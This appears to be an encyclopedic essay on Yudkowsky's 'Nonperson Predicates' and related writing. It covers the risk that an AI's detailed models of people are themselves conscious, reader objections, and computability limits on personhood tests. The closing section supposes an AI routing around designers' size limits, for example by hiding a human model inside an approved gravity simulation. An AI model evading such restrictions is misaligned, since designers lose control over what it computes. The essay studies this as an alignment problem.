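# Yudkowsky's "Nonperson Predicates" and the problem of people simulated inside an AI's models

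## The 2008 post and its argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, published the short essay *Nonperson Predicates* on the blog Overcoming Bias on 27 December 2008. It describes a moral danger in how an AI might predict people. Suppose engineers build a powerful AI to predict the world around it, including the engineers themselves. To predict whether one of them, Anna, will approve a request on Monday morning, the AI builds a model of her. A crude model holds a few facts about her habits. A better one reproduces more of what goes on in her head, such as her memory of the last failure, her irritation at the early hour, and even what she would answer if asked whether she was conscious. Yudkowsky argued that such a model could become detailed enough to be a person itself. The AI would still delete it and try another if its predictions about Anna turned out wrong.

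Yudkowsky wanted a safeguard he called a nonperson predicate. In programming, a predicate is a function that gives one of two answers about its input. This one would examine a computation and, where it could, certify that the computation is not a person. "Person" here means any being, biologically human or not, whose experiences or interests count morally as a human's do.

Yudkowsky presented the danger as a subproblem of Friendly AI. According to Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, he coined that term for superintelligent systems that reliably implement human values. The name does not imply a friendly character, and Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, his proposal for what such a system should aim at, remarked that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. The wiki entry *Friendly artificial intelligence* on LessWrong, the forum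 that now hosts his essays, defines an open problem in the field as one that a builder must solve to create a Friendly AI but could plausibly skip when creating a superintelligence with random values. The problem of people inside models fits that definition well, because an AI could predict Anna perfectly while killing thousands of near-copies of her, and nothing in its output would show it.

### The steps of the argument

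Laid out in order, with the confidence Yudkowsky attached to each step, the argument runs as follows.

1. An AI that operates among people will look for the models that best predict what they do and say. He states this as fact.
2. Accurate prediction favours detailed models, whose parts correspond to parts of the thing they represent. He states this as fact too, on the strength of an analogy with astronomy.
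3. The most accurate model of a human "may well be" a person, though not necessarily the same person as the original. When a sufficiently powerful mind models a human as accurately as possible, and has no aversion to creating a sentient being inside itself, he thinks it "likely (though not certain)" that this happens automatically.
4. A reasoner tries many hypotheses and throws most of them away. He says this of humans, and for an AI he only asks: what if the number were in the millions, billions or trillions?
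5. The AI may therefore create people and kill them on a scale with no precedent.

He calls none of this certain. The claim about accurate models of humans bears most of the weight, and he hedges it twice.

Yudkowsky uses the history of astronomy to show why an AI would build detailed models. Early models of the planets used epicycles, circles moving on other circles, and did not much resemble the solar system. Later models based on the law of gravity did resemble it, and were accurate enough for astronomers to deduce the existence of Neptune from unexplained irregularities in the motion of Uranus. Yudkowsky describes this as "Simulation, not just abstraction", because someone had to calculate the position of a simplified Uranus from moment to moment.

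Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams predicted Neptune's position independently. *Towards Strong AI* (2024) recounts that both used perturbation theory (formulas for how far one planet's pull shifts another from its simple orbit) and the Titius-Bode law, a rule of thumb for the spacing of planets. *The contrivance of Neptune* (2016) counts seven unknowns in the problem: Neptune's mass, its orbital period, the time of its conjunction with Uranus, and four constants for the path Uranus would follow if left alone. Le Verrier's surviving calculations fill about 1,300 handwritten pages, according to *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017). Yet they treat Uranus as a moving point described by a few numbers, with no atmosphere or interior.

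A model can be extremely accurate and still leave out nearly everything if the quantity it predicts depends on only a few things, as an orbit does. It seems reasonable to guess that human conversation depends on many more, but Yudkowsky gives no evidence either way. A more basic gap in the analogy is that it doesn't explain why a model of a mind should have experiences when the model of Uranus on paper had no gravity.

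### Why a model might have experiences

Yudkowsky leaves that question to his April 2008 essay "Zombies! Zombies?", and refers any reader who is not yet worried to it. A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being that matches a human atom for atom and behaves identically but has no consciousness. The essay's sequel, "The Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle", briefly restates the case against zombies. When you attend to your own awareness, you say in your head that you are aware of being aware, and you can then say so aloud or type it. Consciousness is therefore among the causes of the typed sentence. A zombie would type the same sentence through the same chain of causes, so whatever the word "consciousness" refers to must be present in the zombie too, which contradicts the definition of a zombie.

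The philosopher David Chalmers, the essay's main target, does not accept this. According to a summary quoted in *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia*, he holds that a being that knew the position of every particle would still need to be told that humans have experiences. Scott Alexander reopened the dispute with that piece in 2025. The dispute has limited bearing on the problem of simulated people, however, because Chalmers's claim is about what is logically possible. Someone can agree that zombies are conceivable and still think that, in the actual universe, anything organised like a brain is conscious.

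A model inside an AI is not an atom-for-atom copy of anyone, so the argument has to extend beyond exact copies. Yudkowsky first imagines someone flipping a switch across the room. The switch's gravity disturbs every particle in your brain, but far less than ordinary heat does. You would expect to go on talking about consciousness for almost exactly the same reasons, so you should expect to stay conscious. He then imagines a debate about tiny robots that replace your neurons one at a time, each with the same connections and responses as the neuron it replaces. Albert thinks nothing important has changed, Bernice thinks you have died and nobody is there, and Charles thinks somebody conscious is there, but a different person.

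Yudkowsky sides with Albert but leaves his reasons to later essays. This is a real gap in the argument, because the case for simulated people depends on the step from saying that a copy with identical atoms would be conscious to saying that anything with similar workings would be. The disagreement between Albert and Charles matters much less. The AI would have no victims if Bernice were right, but if the model of Anna is conscious, someone dies when the AI deletes it, even if that person isn't Anna.

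In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, which followed two days later, Yudkowsky argues that a machine could talk like a human without being conscious. One of his examples is a giant lookup table, which stores a ready-made response to every possible input. A table covering every conversation of twenty ten-word remarks, with a vocabulary of 850 words, would need 850<sup>200</sup> entries, or about 7.6 × 10<sup>585</sup>. He thinks a table that talked like a human would not be conscious if someone had drawn it out of a bin by pure chance, because "there's got to be more to it than inputs and outputs." He also thinks that when a chatbot remixes things people have said about consciousness, the conscious beings are the people who produced the original text, not the chatbot.

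This narrows the 2008 argument considerably. Yudkowsky's principle applies to a model of Anna if it reports having experiences because it runs a process like the one in her head, but not if it gives the same report because her recorded remarks make those words probable. He claims that the best model would think itself to be the person it represents, but he adds in brackets "for purposes of prediction via similarity", which assumes the AI predicts people by imitating their inner workings. He never shows that the most accurate predictor has to work that way. However, an AI that worked out its answers in advance to fill in the lookup table would only cause the harm earlier. Someone would have to run a specification of a human brain on every possible input, which would create "uncounted googols of human beings", many of them in agony.

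### From one model to trillions

The argument involves many simulated people because a reasoner tests many hypotheses, and each model of a person might itself be a person. Astronomers likewise had several explanations for the behaviour of Uranus, including that gravity departs from Newton's law at great distances and that the old observations were wrong. Le Verrier rejected the other candidates and concluded that an unseen body, Neptune, was responsible. Rejecting them harmed nobody because they were not models of people.

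Yudkowsky's AI is a Bayesian, meaning that it holds many hypotheses at once and shifts probability among them as evidence arrives. To do this, it must work out how probable each hypothesis made what it just observed. When the hypothesis is a detailed simulation of Anna, the obvious way to do that is to run the simulation. A thousand candidate Annas then means a thousand runs, and most of the candidates will be wrong. The figure of "trillions" is hypothetical, not an estimate, and an efficient AI might need only a handful of runs, but the moral point doesn't depend on there being trillions.

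### Three dismissals

Yudkowsky expected most AI designers to brush the problem aside, and he answered them in advance.

Yudkowsky questions the assumption that an AI clever enough to create a person by accident will be clever enough not to. A human mind may not be the simplest mind that can have experiences, in which case a fairly young AI could produce a conscious model of its programmers before it understood what it had done. His doubt seems right, because nobody has shown why an AI should be able to recognise a person before it can make one. The comments under the post contain an even better reason for doubt. To work out safely what counts as a person, the AI would have to understand consciousness "without ever simulating anything conscious", but simulating minds is a natural way to study them.

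Others would say that the end justifies the means, given how many problems the world already has. Yudkowsky concedes that the weight of the future may outweigh the evil, but insists that the evil is not small: anyone who would balk at killing a million people with a nuclear weapon should balk at this. In *[SEQ RERUN] Nonperson Predicates*, a thread that reopened the post for discussion in January 2013, one commenter accepted that and still favored going ahead, as a determined utilitarian could. The commenter judged even trillions of deaths trivial beside the "astronomical waste" of delaying a vast future by a second. But this calculation counts the deaths only once, when an AI that models people this way would go on killing them for as long as it ran. It also depends on the assumption that solving the problem takes extra time, whereas Yudkowsky suspected that a competent builder of Friendly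 AI would have to understand these matters anyway.

The most serious argument for dismissing the problem is that abstraction will keep the model from being conscious. Where the AI is unsure about Anna, its model will contain a summary instead of the real process, and a model full of summaries could give well-calibrated predictions without being conscious. Yudkowsky replies that this would be very convenient, and asks how anyone knows it is true. An element that the AI labels "abstract" is still part of the computation, and the system of interacting parts may still be sentient.

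He is right about labels, but abstraction can also change what the computer does. A model that stores a 70 per cent chance that Anna is annoyed replaces a process in Anna with a number, much as Le Verrier replaced a planet with a point. In *The Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle*, Yudkowsky sides with a reductionist who expects that someone who understood consciousness could ignore individual neurons and describe the mind by its broad architecture. On that view, a model can be quite abstract and still contain a person. At some coarser level the person must disappear, because a single number is not a person. No one in 2008 could say where that level lay, so even if the dismissal was true of a given model, its designer could not check.

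### What the predicate must do

A designer would not need a full theory of consciousness to do the checking. Yudkowsky thought it enough, in principle, to know when a process is *not* conscious. His definition reflects this. A nonperson predicate is a function *N* that takes a computation *x* and obeys one rule:

- if *x* is a person, then *N*(*x*) = 1;
- if *x* is not a person, then *N*(*x*) may be 0 or 1.

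It follows that *N*(*x*) = 0 guarantees that *x* is not a person, but when *N*(*x*) = 1, *x* may or may not be a person. The convention is easy to misread, since 1 looks like a "yes". *Nonperson predicate* (Yudkowsky, 2015) replaced 0 with "Definitely not a person" and 1 with "Don't know".

In logic's terms, a test is *sound* if it never clears a person, and *complete* if it clears everything that is not a person. Yudkowsky demands soundness and gives up completeness because wrongly clearing a person is much worse than failing to clear a harmless model. If the test fails to clear a harmless model, the AI has to predict with a cruder one. If the test clears a person, the AI may run, and then delete, as many people of that kind as it finds useful. Yudkowsky also warned in 2015 that an AI under pressure to predict humans well would tend to find any loopholes in the test.

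An AI can combine several predicates and run a model if any of them returns 0. If each predicate is sound, the combination is too, because a person gets a 1 from all of them. Adding a sound predicate can only enlarge the set of models the AI may run. The LessWrong wiki describes a practical version with many predicates of increasing complexity. A quick test clears most models, and the AI applies slower tests only to the rest, which Yudkowsky hoped would mostly be models of actual people.

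Adding predicates makes the set more useful but also more dangerous, a weakness that neither text states explicitly. In most safety engineering, extra layers help because all of them must fail before anyone gets hurt. Here one faulty test is enough, since a single 0 gives permission. If each of ten predicates has an independent 1 per cent chance of being unsound, the chance that at least one is unsound is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or nearly 10 per cent.

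The table below shows the results of three invented tests on four programs. The last program is a whole-brain emulation, which copies the workings of a human brain in full detail. We assume, as Yudkowsky does, that it would be a person.

| Program | Person? | Useless test: clears only rocks | Useful test: clears programs that store at most 1,000 numbers | Unsafe test: clears anything without living cells |
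|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Orbit model | No | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Statistical model of a shopper (200 buying habits) | No | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole-brain emulation | Yes | 1 | 1 | **0** |

The test that clears only rocks is adapted from Yudkowsky's example of a useless predicate. It is sound, but no one could build a working AI under it. The test for living cells gets three programs right and the fourth catastrophically wrong. The test that counts stored numbers works as well as one could ask on all four, provided that no person fits into a thousand numbers, which is plausible but nobody has proved.

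Anna is the harder case because the useful test returns 1 for a model that tracks her moods, plans and memories with fifty thousand numbers, whether or not that model is a person. The AI must then do without the model, or its designers must find another sound test that can distinguish a detailed description of Anna from a second Anna.

Yudkowsky wrote that he had no nonperson predicates, or at least "no nontrivial ones", but he was fairly optimistic about finding one. He doubted that the problem was difficult "in any absolute sense" and attributed the difficulty to his own confusion, which he had experienced before with other questions that seemed impossible. That experience is weak support for a forecast about consciousness. He also suspected that in practice nobody can "halfway stop being confused". This weakens the proposal's advantage, since a designer who wanted only the easier half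 of the answer might have to find all of it. Readers later used arguments from the theory of computation to object that a perfect test was impossible, which Yudkowsky had not argued himself.

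## Companion essays, CEV and the first objections

A nonperson predicate would protect people whom an AI might simulate, but the AI itself could also be a person. Yudkowsky discussed that possibility in "Nonsentient Optimizers", published the same day as "Nonperson Predicates". He wanted a powerful goal-directed AI that its designers know is not a person. His simplest reason was that he was not "ready to be a father". According to the wiki summary quoted in *[SEQ RERUN] Nonsentient Optimizers*, a 2013 discussion thread, he meant that whoever creates a new kind of person must make sure that it leads a life worth living. Yudkowsky hoped to solve the problem of Friendly AI without also having to work out how to give such a person a good life.

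### Why the AI should not be a person

Yudkowsky expected designing a nonsentient AI to be easier than finding a useful nonperson predicate. The designers need only one safe design, and they can discard any they are unsure about. A predicate has to work on whatever models the AI produces, and it is of little use unless it identifies as nonpersons some models that predict human decisions well. This is harder because those models have to predict a person, while an AI doesn't have to plan the way a human does.

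The comparison seems right, but an AI that is not a person can still contain people. Suppose its designers prove that its planning system has no experiences. If the AI then builds a detailed model of Anna, the computer also runs that model, which the proof doesn't cover. Arbital, an online encyclopedia with much of Yudkowsky's writing on AI, adds another case in its entry on mindcrime, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for moral harm done inside an AI's own computations. An AI considering how to improve itself may model its possible successors, and some of those models could be conscious even if the present AI is not.

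Yudkowsky's hope that a nonsentient design exists rests on an analogy with free will. He had heard people say that Friendly AI is impossible because an intelligence must have free will. They probably meant that any real mind could choose evil, so nobody could know in advance that it would be good. Yudkowsky thought that people are confused about free will because they compare several actions before they know which one they will take. An AI would compare actions too, but its designers could leave out the agonised choice between good and evil. He hoped that someone who understood consciousness as well as he thought he understood free will could design an AI without consciousness.

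The analogy could just as easily support the opposite conclusion. Explaining free will left in place the process of choosing, which every planner has. An explanation of consciousness might likewise show that anything able to plan well is conscious. Yudkowsky admitted two days later that he was still "somewhat confused" about the subject, and called the nonsentient design only "probably" easier.

### The cheesecake makers

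He gave his strongest reason in the next essay, "Can't Unbirth a Child". Suppose someone creates a sentient AI that is lonely. It breaks into the world's computers and creates trillions of others, each a separate person. They are not hostile. They support themselves, pay for their living space and care about one another, but they also care very strongly about making giant cheesecakes. Then they sue for legal rights and try to register to vote.

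Humans have no good option left in this story, even though nobody behaves badly. If they refuse, a tiny minority rules over trillions of people because it got there first. If they agree, 99.9 per cent of the galaxy may go to cheesecake, which stands for anything that the newcomers value and humans, on reflection, would not. Yudkowsky's only advice was not to create the newcomers. One reader said he would be "pretty happy" with the remaining 0.1 per cent, since most possible futures are worse. Another pointed out years later that the two sides could share the galaxy if the newcomers, like most humans, were content with part of what they wanted.

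The general argument for building a nonsentient AI is that designers can make it sentient later, whereas they can't undo the creation of a person. If they give a nonsentient program the wrong goals, they can rewrite it without wronging it. Building a nonsentient AI also avoids creating what Yudkowsky called "a really big citizen", a superintelligence that runs a trillion threads, each with the moral weight of a human, and so outweighs the whole species. The same reasoning counts against throwaway models of Anna, because deleting a person does not restore the situation before she existed.

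People who argue for keeping options open tend to overlook the harm caused by waiting, and one reader brought up the children who die because cures come too late. That objection is weaker than usual here because Yudkowsky proposed starting with a nonsentient superintelligence, not doing without one, so the only delay is the extra time that design takes. A more serious problem is that the option stays open only if the designers can tell whether their AI is sentient. If they wrongly believe it isn't, they have already created a sentient being.

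Yudkowsky wrote these essays for his Fun Theory sequence, a series from the winter of 2008–09 about what would make a future worth living in. Its themes include challenge, novelty and living by one's own strength. In "Amputation of Destiny", posted on 29 December, he applied them to the Culture, the spacefaring utopia in Iain M. Banks's novels. Its human citizens live in perfect health for about four hundred years, while artificial superintelligences called Minds run everything important. Yudkowsky compared the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, who defeats the White Witch while the children, the supposed heroes, are "just along for the ride". He concluded that a programmer who creates a sentient superintelligence may be handing humanity's leading role to someone else, and that no programmer has the authority to do that alone.

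A nonsentient superintelligence could make human effort pointless as easily as a sentient one, and humans would keep their leading role only if it held back. Its lack of experience matters because holding it back would not mean holding back a person for the sake of human pride. Robin Hanson, the economist who had founded Overcoming Bias, complained that the posts mostly stated Yudkowsky's intuitions without engaging with moral philosophy. Yudkowsky replied that he did not know what an argument about ultimate values could be, beyond sharing the mental images that call up a preference. Banks eventually wrote about simulated people himself in *The Hydrogen Sonata*, which sets out the problem explicitly and in detail, according to a commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] Nonsentient Optimizers*.

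### What CEV would have to model

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), comes from the same reluctance to decide for everyone else. The AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". It would act only where those wishes agree, and the programmers would not write their own moral views into it. Yudkowsky introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in the sense relevant to CEV, Fred wants box B.

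Nobody needs to simulate Fred to work that out. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* has an equally easy case, in which a friend asks for orange juice and you bring lemonade because it is all the refrigerator holds. But Yudkowsky soon moves to harder cases. Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is protecting other people. The AI looks inside Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, although he sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. It then works out what Fred would think if he hated Steve less, and finds that he would be horrified.

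Records of Fred's past behaviour may not be enough to predict this calmer Fred, because he has never existed. The natural way to predict him is to build a model with parts that correspond to Fred's hatred and his beliefs, change one part, and see what happens to the rest. CEV therefore gives some support to the weakest step in the 2008 argument. An AI might be able to predict what people do without imitating how they think, but predicting how they would think if they were different would be much harder without that imitation.

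CEV could also require many models. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to extrapolate people together, since they would influence one another as they grew. He also wanted it to measure "spread", his term for how far the outcome depends on chance or on things the AI cannot compute. An obvious way to measure spread is to repeat the extrapolation with small changes. A hundred runs with the six billion people he mentions would come to 600 billion lives. Each life would last long enough for the person to outgrow their present opinions, then end when the AI had its answer.

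That figure is only an illustration, and much of the work might not need anything so elaborate. An AI can know without simulating anyone that nearly everyone would object to being turned into paperclips. Detailed models become tempting where people disagree and might change their minds after further thought. Arbital's mindcrime entry lists extrapolated volition among the proposals that explicitly call for modelling humans in detail. Arbital also recommends giving a first advanced AI some limited task instead of CEV, though its reason is that CEV is too hard to get right at the first attempt.

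### Could the AI solve the problem itself?

The first commenter on Yudkowsky's post about nonperson predicates (apparently Hanson, judging by a later reply that alludes to him) asked why anyone would bother to build a Friendly AI if they had to settle every hard moral question beforehand. If CEV lets an AI answer moral questions that its programmers cannot, it could presumably answer the question of personhood too. Yudkowsky replied that this question was different, because the AI might create people while working it out.

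Another commenter asked why humans should find the problem easier than a massively powerful AI that shared our values. Someone replied that humans have an advantage because our minds are too limited to create a person by thinking about one. An AI has to learn a good deal about the world before it can understand a rule against simulating people, and it might break the rule while learning.

The mindcrime entry at Arbital gives a later, stronger version of Yudkowsky's reply. If we ask an AI to predict what we would say about personhood after a thousand years of thought, it may well model people reflecting on their own consciousness. According to the entry, even asking the AI to reason abstractly about consciousness is "unusually likely" to produce conscious models, so we would need the answer before we could safely ask the question. The entry also warns against tolerating such models "temporarily"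 while the AI works out how to do without them, because the AI could do tremendous harm in the meantime.

The thousand-year request does look dangerous. It calls for a model that talks about its own experience for the reasons a human would, which is the kind of model that Yudkowsky's argument against zombies implies is conscious. The claim about abstract reasoning is much weaker. Philosophers and neuroscientists have studied consciousness for generations without creating anyone, unless imagining a mind, as novelists do, also creates a person. An AI could read their work, propose tests and look for mistakes in them without modelling any particular mind. Its designers could also give it too little memory to hold a person. That would require a crude nonperson predicate, such as a limit on stored numbers, but they could have one long before they had a test that could show that a good model of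 Anna isn't a person.

Breaking the circle therefore depends on whether a system too small to contain a person could still be clever enough to help, which nobody knows. Arbital also lists a way of breaking it that would do some moral harm. The AI would help explain consciousness while creating relatively few people, keeping them happy or at least free of suffering, and storing them afterwards.

Yudkowsky's reply shows that designers have to do at least some of the work on personhood before they leave the rest to the AI, though they may not have to do much. A commenter under his post pointed out that "sentient being" and "person whose wishes CEV should extrapolate" can have different definitions. Designers could specify whose wishes count by pointing at existing people. Few creatures alive today are borderline cases, apart from chimpanzees, some babies and some patients. The AI could then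 work out the wider category for itself, provided it created nobody while doing so.

### Moral objections from readers

Other readers doubted that the AI would be doing anything terrible. One, Doug, asked whether a human who tried to predict people would run the same risk. Another commenter answered that novelists do worse, since the standard advice is to be cruel to one's characters. The commenter thought this was probably all right because the people in our heads are not very detailed, but foresaw unscrupulous editors using AI authors to torture virtual people for a better story. A novelist's brain is already running the novelist's own mind, so it has no room for a second human mind at full detail. But that is reassuring only if being a person requires something like a full human mind, which Yudkowsky had questioned.

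A commenter called Anonymous Coward asked why it would be cruel to destroy a conscious model that died painlessly and would otherwise never have existed. Another reader asked in return whether your parents should have the right to kill you painlessly now. Anonymous Coward accepted that the logic led there and said he had found no way to refute it, though he did not claim to live by it. His argument confuses the decision to create a mind with the decision to end it. In a comment on "Can't Unbirth a Child", a reader described a brain emulation that wakes up, lives happily for one day, goes to bed and never runs again. One happy day may well be better than nothing, which is a reason to start the emulation. By evening, the choice is whether to give it another day, and the fact that it once didn't exist has no bearing on that choice.

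Even if painless deletion were harmless, the AI could do a lot of harm to simulated people before deleting them. One commenter suggested that an AI trying to find out whether people like being burned could simulate Yudkowsky on fire and see how he responded. This may be the stronger form of the worry, because it doesn't depend on any view about why death is bad.

Tim Tyler thought death is bad mainly because valuable things get lost, and that the AI could scan digital people and keep whatever was of value. A reader asked how Tyler would feel if it kept his expert knowledge of Scandinavian baseball scores and erased the rest. A commenter, Silas, had a better version, in which the AI may create any person it likes as long as it sets aside enough resources to restart that person later. He acknowledged that, with limited resources, the AI would still have to know which models need saving.

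So an AI that can store models still needs a nonperson predicate, but a cautious one restricts the AI less, since the AI can run a model that the test fails to clear and keep a copy. Another commenter noted that if the AI is deterministic, a complete log of its inputs is enough to recreate any of its past states, though he conceded that this does nothing about suffering. It is also unclear how much a stored person gains if nobody restarts them. Someone argued that the AI could freely delete or alter a saved snapshot because a snapshot isn't conscious. A reader replied that the same would be true of a person in cryogenic suspension.

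Several commenters objected that personhood comes in degrees. One cared less about a dog than about a human, even less about a fly, and least about a clockwork fly. Another observed that we treat personhood as all-or-nothing because only one species talks back to us. He added that we handle children by picking an age of majority, which he called "an obvious dirty hack". A third asked at what point a human would stop being a person if someone took them apart atom by atom.

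A nonperson predicate can cope with a blurred boundary, because it can return "don't know" throughout the blurred region. Large numbers of models are a harder problem. If moral weight comes in degrees and adds up, a trillion models that each have a thousandth of a human's moral weight would together have as much as a billion humans. The predicate might still classify each one as "definitely not a person". Testing models one at a time is then not enough, and the AI also needs a limit on how many it runs.

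One reader thought that Yudkowsky was solving the wrong problem, and should worry about humans creating and destroying intelligent AIs before worrying about AIs doing the same to simulated humans. But Yudkowsky had addressed that worry in "Nonsentient Optimizers", published the same day as the original post. In the same thread, one commenter argued that a powerful AI need not have experiences just because a simulated human does, and that designers could also build AIs that were happy to be deleted. Another replied that building such AIs would be as immoral as creating a race of super-soldiers whose only purpose was to fight our wars. A nonsentient optimizer would avoid that dispute, because there would be nobody whose consent its designers had to arrange.

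## Whether a reliable test can exist

Readers of Yudkowsky's post argued that no perfect test for personhood can exist, and the claim also appears in the LessWrong wiki. In one version of the wiki entry, this is a "trivial consequence" of Rice's theorem, itself a trivial consequence of the halting problem. Another version leaves out Rice's theorem. The conclusion is probably right, but the argument for it is not trivial, and Yudkowsky never asked for a perfect test.

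The halting problem is the task of working out whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this in every case. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post asked how we could tell whether a program will be conscious if we can't tell without running it whether it will stop. Someone replied that this overstates Turing's result. It is easy to see that some simple programs stop and that others loop for ever. Turing ruled out only a single method that works for all programs.

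### What Rice's theorem leaves out

Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to almost every question about what a program computes. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) introduces it with the function that adds 1 to a number. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program computes that function. For any program M, we could write a new program that runs M, discards the result, and then adds 1 to its input. The new program adds 1 if M halts and never answers if it doesn't, so the checker would reveal whether M halts. Turing proved that no program can do that for every M. The same argument works for any property that some computed functions have and others lack.

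The theorem applies only to properties shared by all programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs. Fox's *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) contrasts these with traits that depend on how a machine is built. One such trait is having exactly ten internal states, which a program can check by counting them.

Personhood may also depend on how a program works. A giant lookup table can give the same replies as a simulated brain, and Yudkowsky thought that such a table need not be conscious. *On The Computability of Detecting Machine Consciousness* (Hertel, 2024) gives a simpler example of two machines that accept every input. One accepts immediately, while the other first runs a short conscious computation and ignores the result. Their outputs are identical but only one is conscious, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to the question of which programs are conscious.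 The commenter who first brought up the theorem wrote that undecidability seemed to follow if personhood is a property of the function computed, but the wiki dropped that condition.

None of this makes personhood decidable. Fox points out that some traits that depend on a machine's construction are also undecidable. One example is "has an even number of states and halts on every input". Adding an idle state to a machine with an odd number of states makes the number even, so a checker for this trait could also determine whether any machine halts on every input, which no program can do.

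### A person who exists only if a program halts

A more direct argument starts from the halting problem. Assume that a full simulation of Anna's brain is a person and someone has a perfect test.

1. Take any program M, with its input.
2. Write a new program that runs M and, if M ever halts, simulates Anna.
3. Apply the test to the new program. If it contains a person, M halts. If it doesn't, M runs for ever.

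The test would then solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. But the third step assumes that running M creates no person, which Hertel considers a serious gap. M might run forever and contain a conscious being. The test would correctly report a person, and we would wrongly conclude that M halts. We could close the gap by replacing M with an unconscious program that computes the same thing, but nobody knows whether one always exists.

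Hertel avoids this problem with a program, here called Contrary, that contradicts the test. Contrary takes the text of any program and applies the test to that program running on its own text. If the test reports consciousness, Contrary stops. If the test reports none, Contrary runs something conscious. The test is therefore wrong about Contrary running on its own text: if it reports consciousness, Contrary stops without producing any, and if it reports none, Contrary produces some.

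This version assumes nothing about M, but it does assume that the test itself is never conscious. Hertel therefore concludes only that an infallible test would have to be capable of consciousness, and conjectures that even a conscious one is impossible. The weaker result is nearly as bad for Yudkowsky's purpose, because a test that might have to become a person to find people could do some of the harm it is meant to prevent.

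Another repair is to replace M with arithmetic. Mathematicians proved in 1970 that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The new program tries whole numbers one after another and simulates Anna only if it finds a solution. A perfect test would reveal whether the equation has a solution, even if the test itself were conscious. The argument still assumes that trying out numbers in an equation never creates a person. Most people would grant that, but in a comment at Arbital, Alexei Andreev said he suspected that any sufficiently large computation, even a multiplication, would accidentally create sentient life.

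### The price of answering "don't know"

The commenter who raised Rice's theorem added that it "doesn't mess up Eliezer's plans at all". He compared a nonperson predicate with a "nonhalting predicate", which returns "doesn't halt" or "I don't know". A crude one could return "doesn't halt" for any program that is a single loop with no exit, and "I don't know" for everything else. It would never be wrong, though it would be useless for most programs. Such tests are consistent with Turing's theorem, and a nonperson predicate may be equally cautious.

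A small change to Contrary shows that a sound test must fail to clear at least one program that contains nobody. Let Contrary simulate Anna if the test clears it, and stop if the test returns "don't know". A sound test can't clear Contrary running on its own text, because Contrary would then simulate Anna and so contain a person. The test must therefore return "don't know", and Contrary stops without having contained anybody. *Life, The Mind, and Everything* (2016) reaches much the same result, that any consistent mathematical theory of consciousness must fail to identify at least one program without consciousness.

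A sound test that always gives one of its two answers, and contains no person itself, must miss infinitely many nonpersons. If it missed only a finite number, its designers could add a list of them to the test and make it perfect, which Hertel's argument rules out.

This limit is less serious than it sounds. Someone wrote Contrary to make a particular test fail, and an AI trying to predict Anna has no use for it. Programmers already use sound but incomplete checks. Many programming languages come with a type checker, which rejects any program that it can't show to be free of certain errors. It also rejects some harmless programs, which the programmer then rewrites in a form that passes. An AI could build its models in the same way, choosing forms that the test can clear. This would work only if some of those forms can predict a human well, and theorems about undecidability don't settle whether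 they can.

### Short runs and Butnaru's regress

An AI predicting what Anna will say on Monday morning doesn't need a program that runs forever. If it limits the program to a million steps, undecidability no longer applies, because running the program for that many steps shows whether it halts within the limit.

Hertel proves a similar result for consciousness, assuming that consciousness obeys laws of physics and that a computer could simulate those laws and report which ones came into play. The detector simulates a physical computer running the program and checks whether the laws of consciousness come into play. But on Hertel's assumptions, a simulation of something conscious is itself conscious, so if a model of Anna is a person, the obvious way to check creates that person. The check would also still require philosophy, because a complete record of the run shows every step but not which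 steps amount to an experience.

There is also no general shortcut. Hertel shows that a detector that isn't conscious can't always give the right answer for a run of *n* steps if it must finish in slightly fewer than *n* steps. But this result, too, concerns tests that must be right about every program. A test that may return "don't know" can be very fast. For example, counting the numbers that a model stores takes a moment, however long the model would run.

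Bogdan Butnaru, another commenter at Arbital, noticed that analyzing a model can be dangerous even if nobody runs it. The test is also a program, and if it is complex enough, examining a model might create people within the test, possibly different from any the model would have contained. This might happen even if the model would have been harmless to run. We therefore need to know that running the test on this model is safe. We can't use the same test to find out, because each run would first need a check of its own, and so on for ever.

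Designers can stop the regress by starting with a test so simple that humans can see it contains nobody, such as the one that counts stored numbers. That test could clear a somewhat more complex one, provided the second also needs little memory, and the designers could build up from there. But this approach limits how clever the tests can become. If it takes an elaborate analysis of Anna's psychology to recognise that a good model of her isn't a person, that analysis may be too large for any simpler test to clear.

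### Gravity models and loopholes

Even a modest test requires designers to know something that is necessary for consciousness, though not what is sufficient for it, as the mindcrime entry at Arbital explains. If consciousness requires a certain amount of memory, for example, they can conclude that any program with less is not conscious. Without a fact like this, they can only list programs that seem harmless.

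Arbital's next difficulty is that designers can't clear a whole class of programs if the class is Turing-complete, meaning that its members can carry out any computation when given suitable data. Its example is a program that models gravity. A model of the Sun and eight planets raises no concern. But if enormous gravitational systems could encode computers, a big enough collection of simulated stars could encode a computer that runs Anna, so knowing that a program only models gravity wouldn't rule out a person inside it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post raised the same worry about the Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the squares of a grid on and off, and asked how complex a game the AI could play before a test should stop clearing it.

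A test has to consider a computation's data as well as its rules. Another commenter observed that Turing-completeness is a property of an algorithm over all possible inputs, not of a single run. A ten-by-ten Game of Life holds only a hundred on-or-off values, which seems too few to contain a person. Designers could rule out people in gravity models and games up to a certain size without ruling them out at every size.

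Size limits are hard to enforce when an AI has a reason to get around them. Arbital connects this with the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. If designers block the most direct ways to model humans, the best remaining way is unusually likely to produce a model that is also conscious. Approving only a short list of safe program types may not help, because the AI could end up with an approved gravity model that secretly encodes a human.

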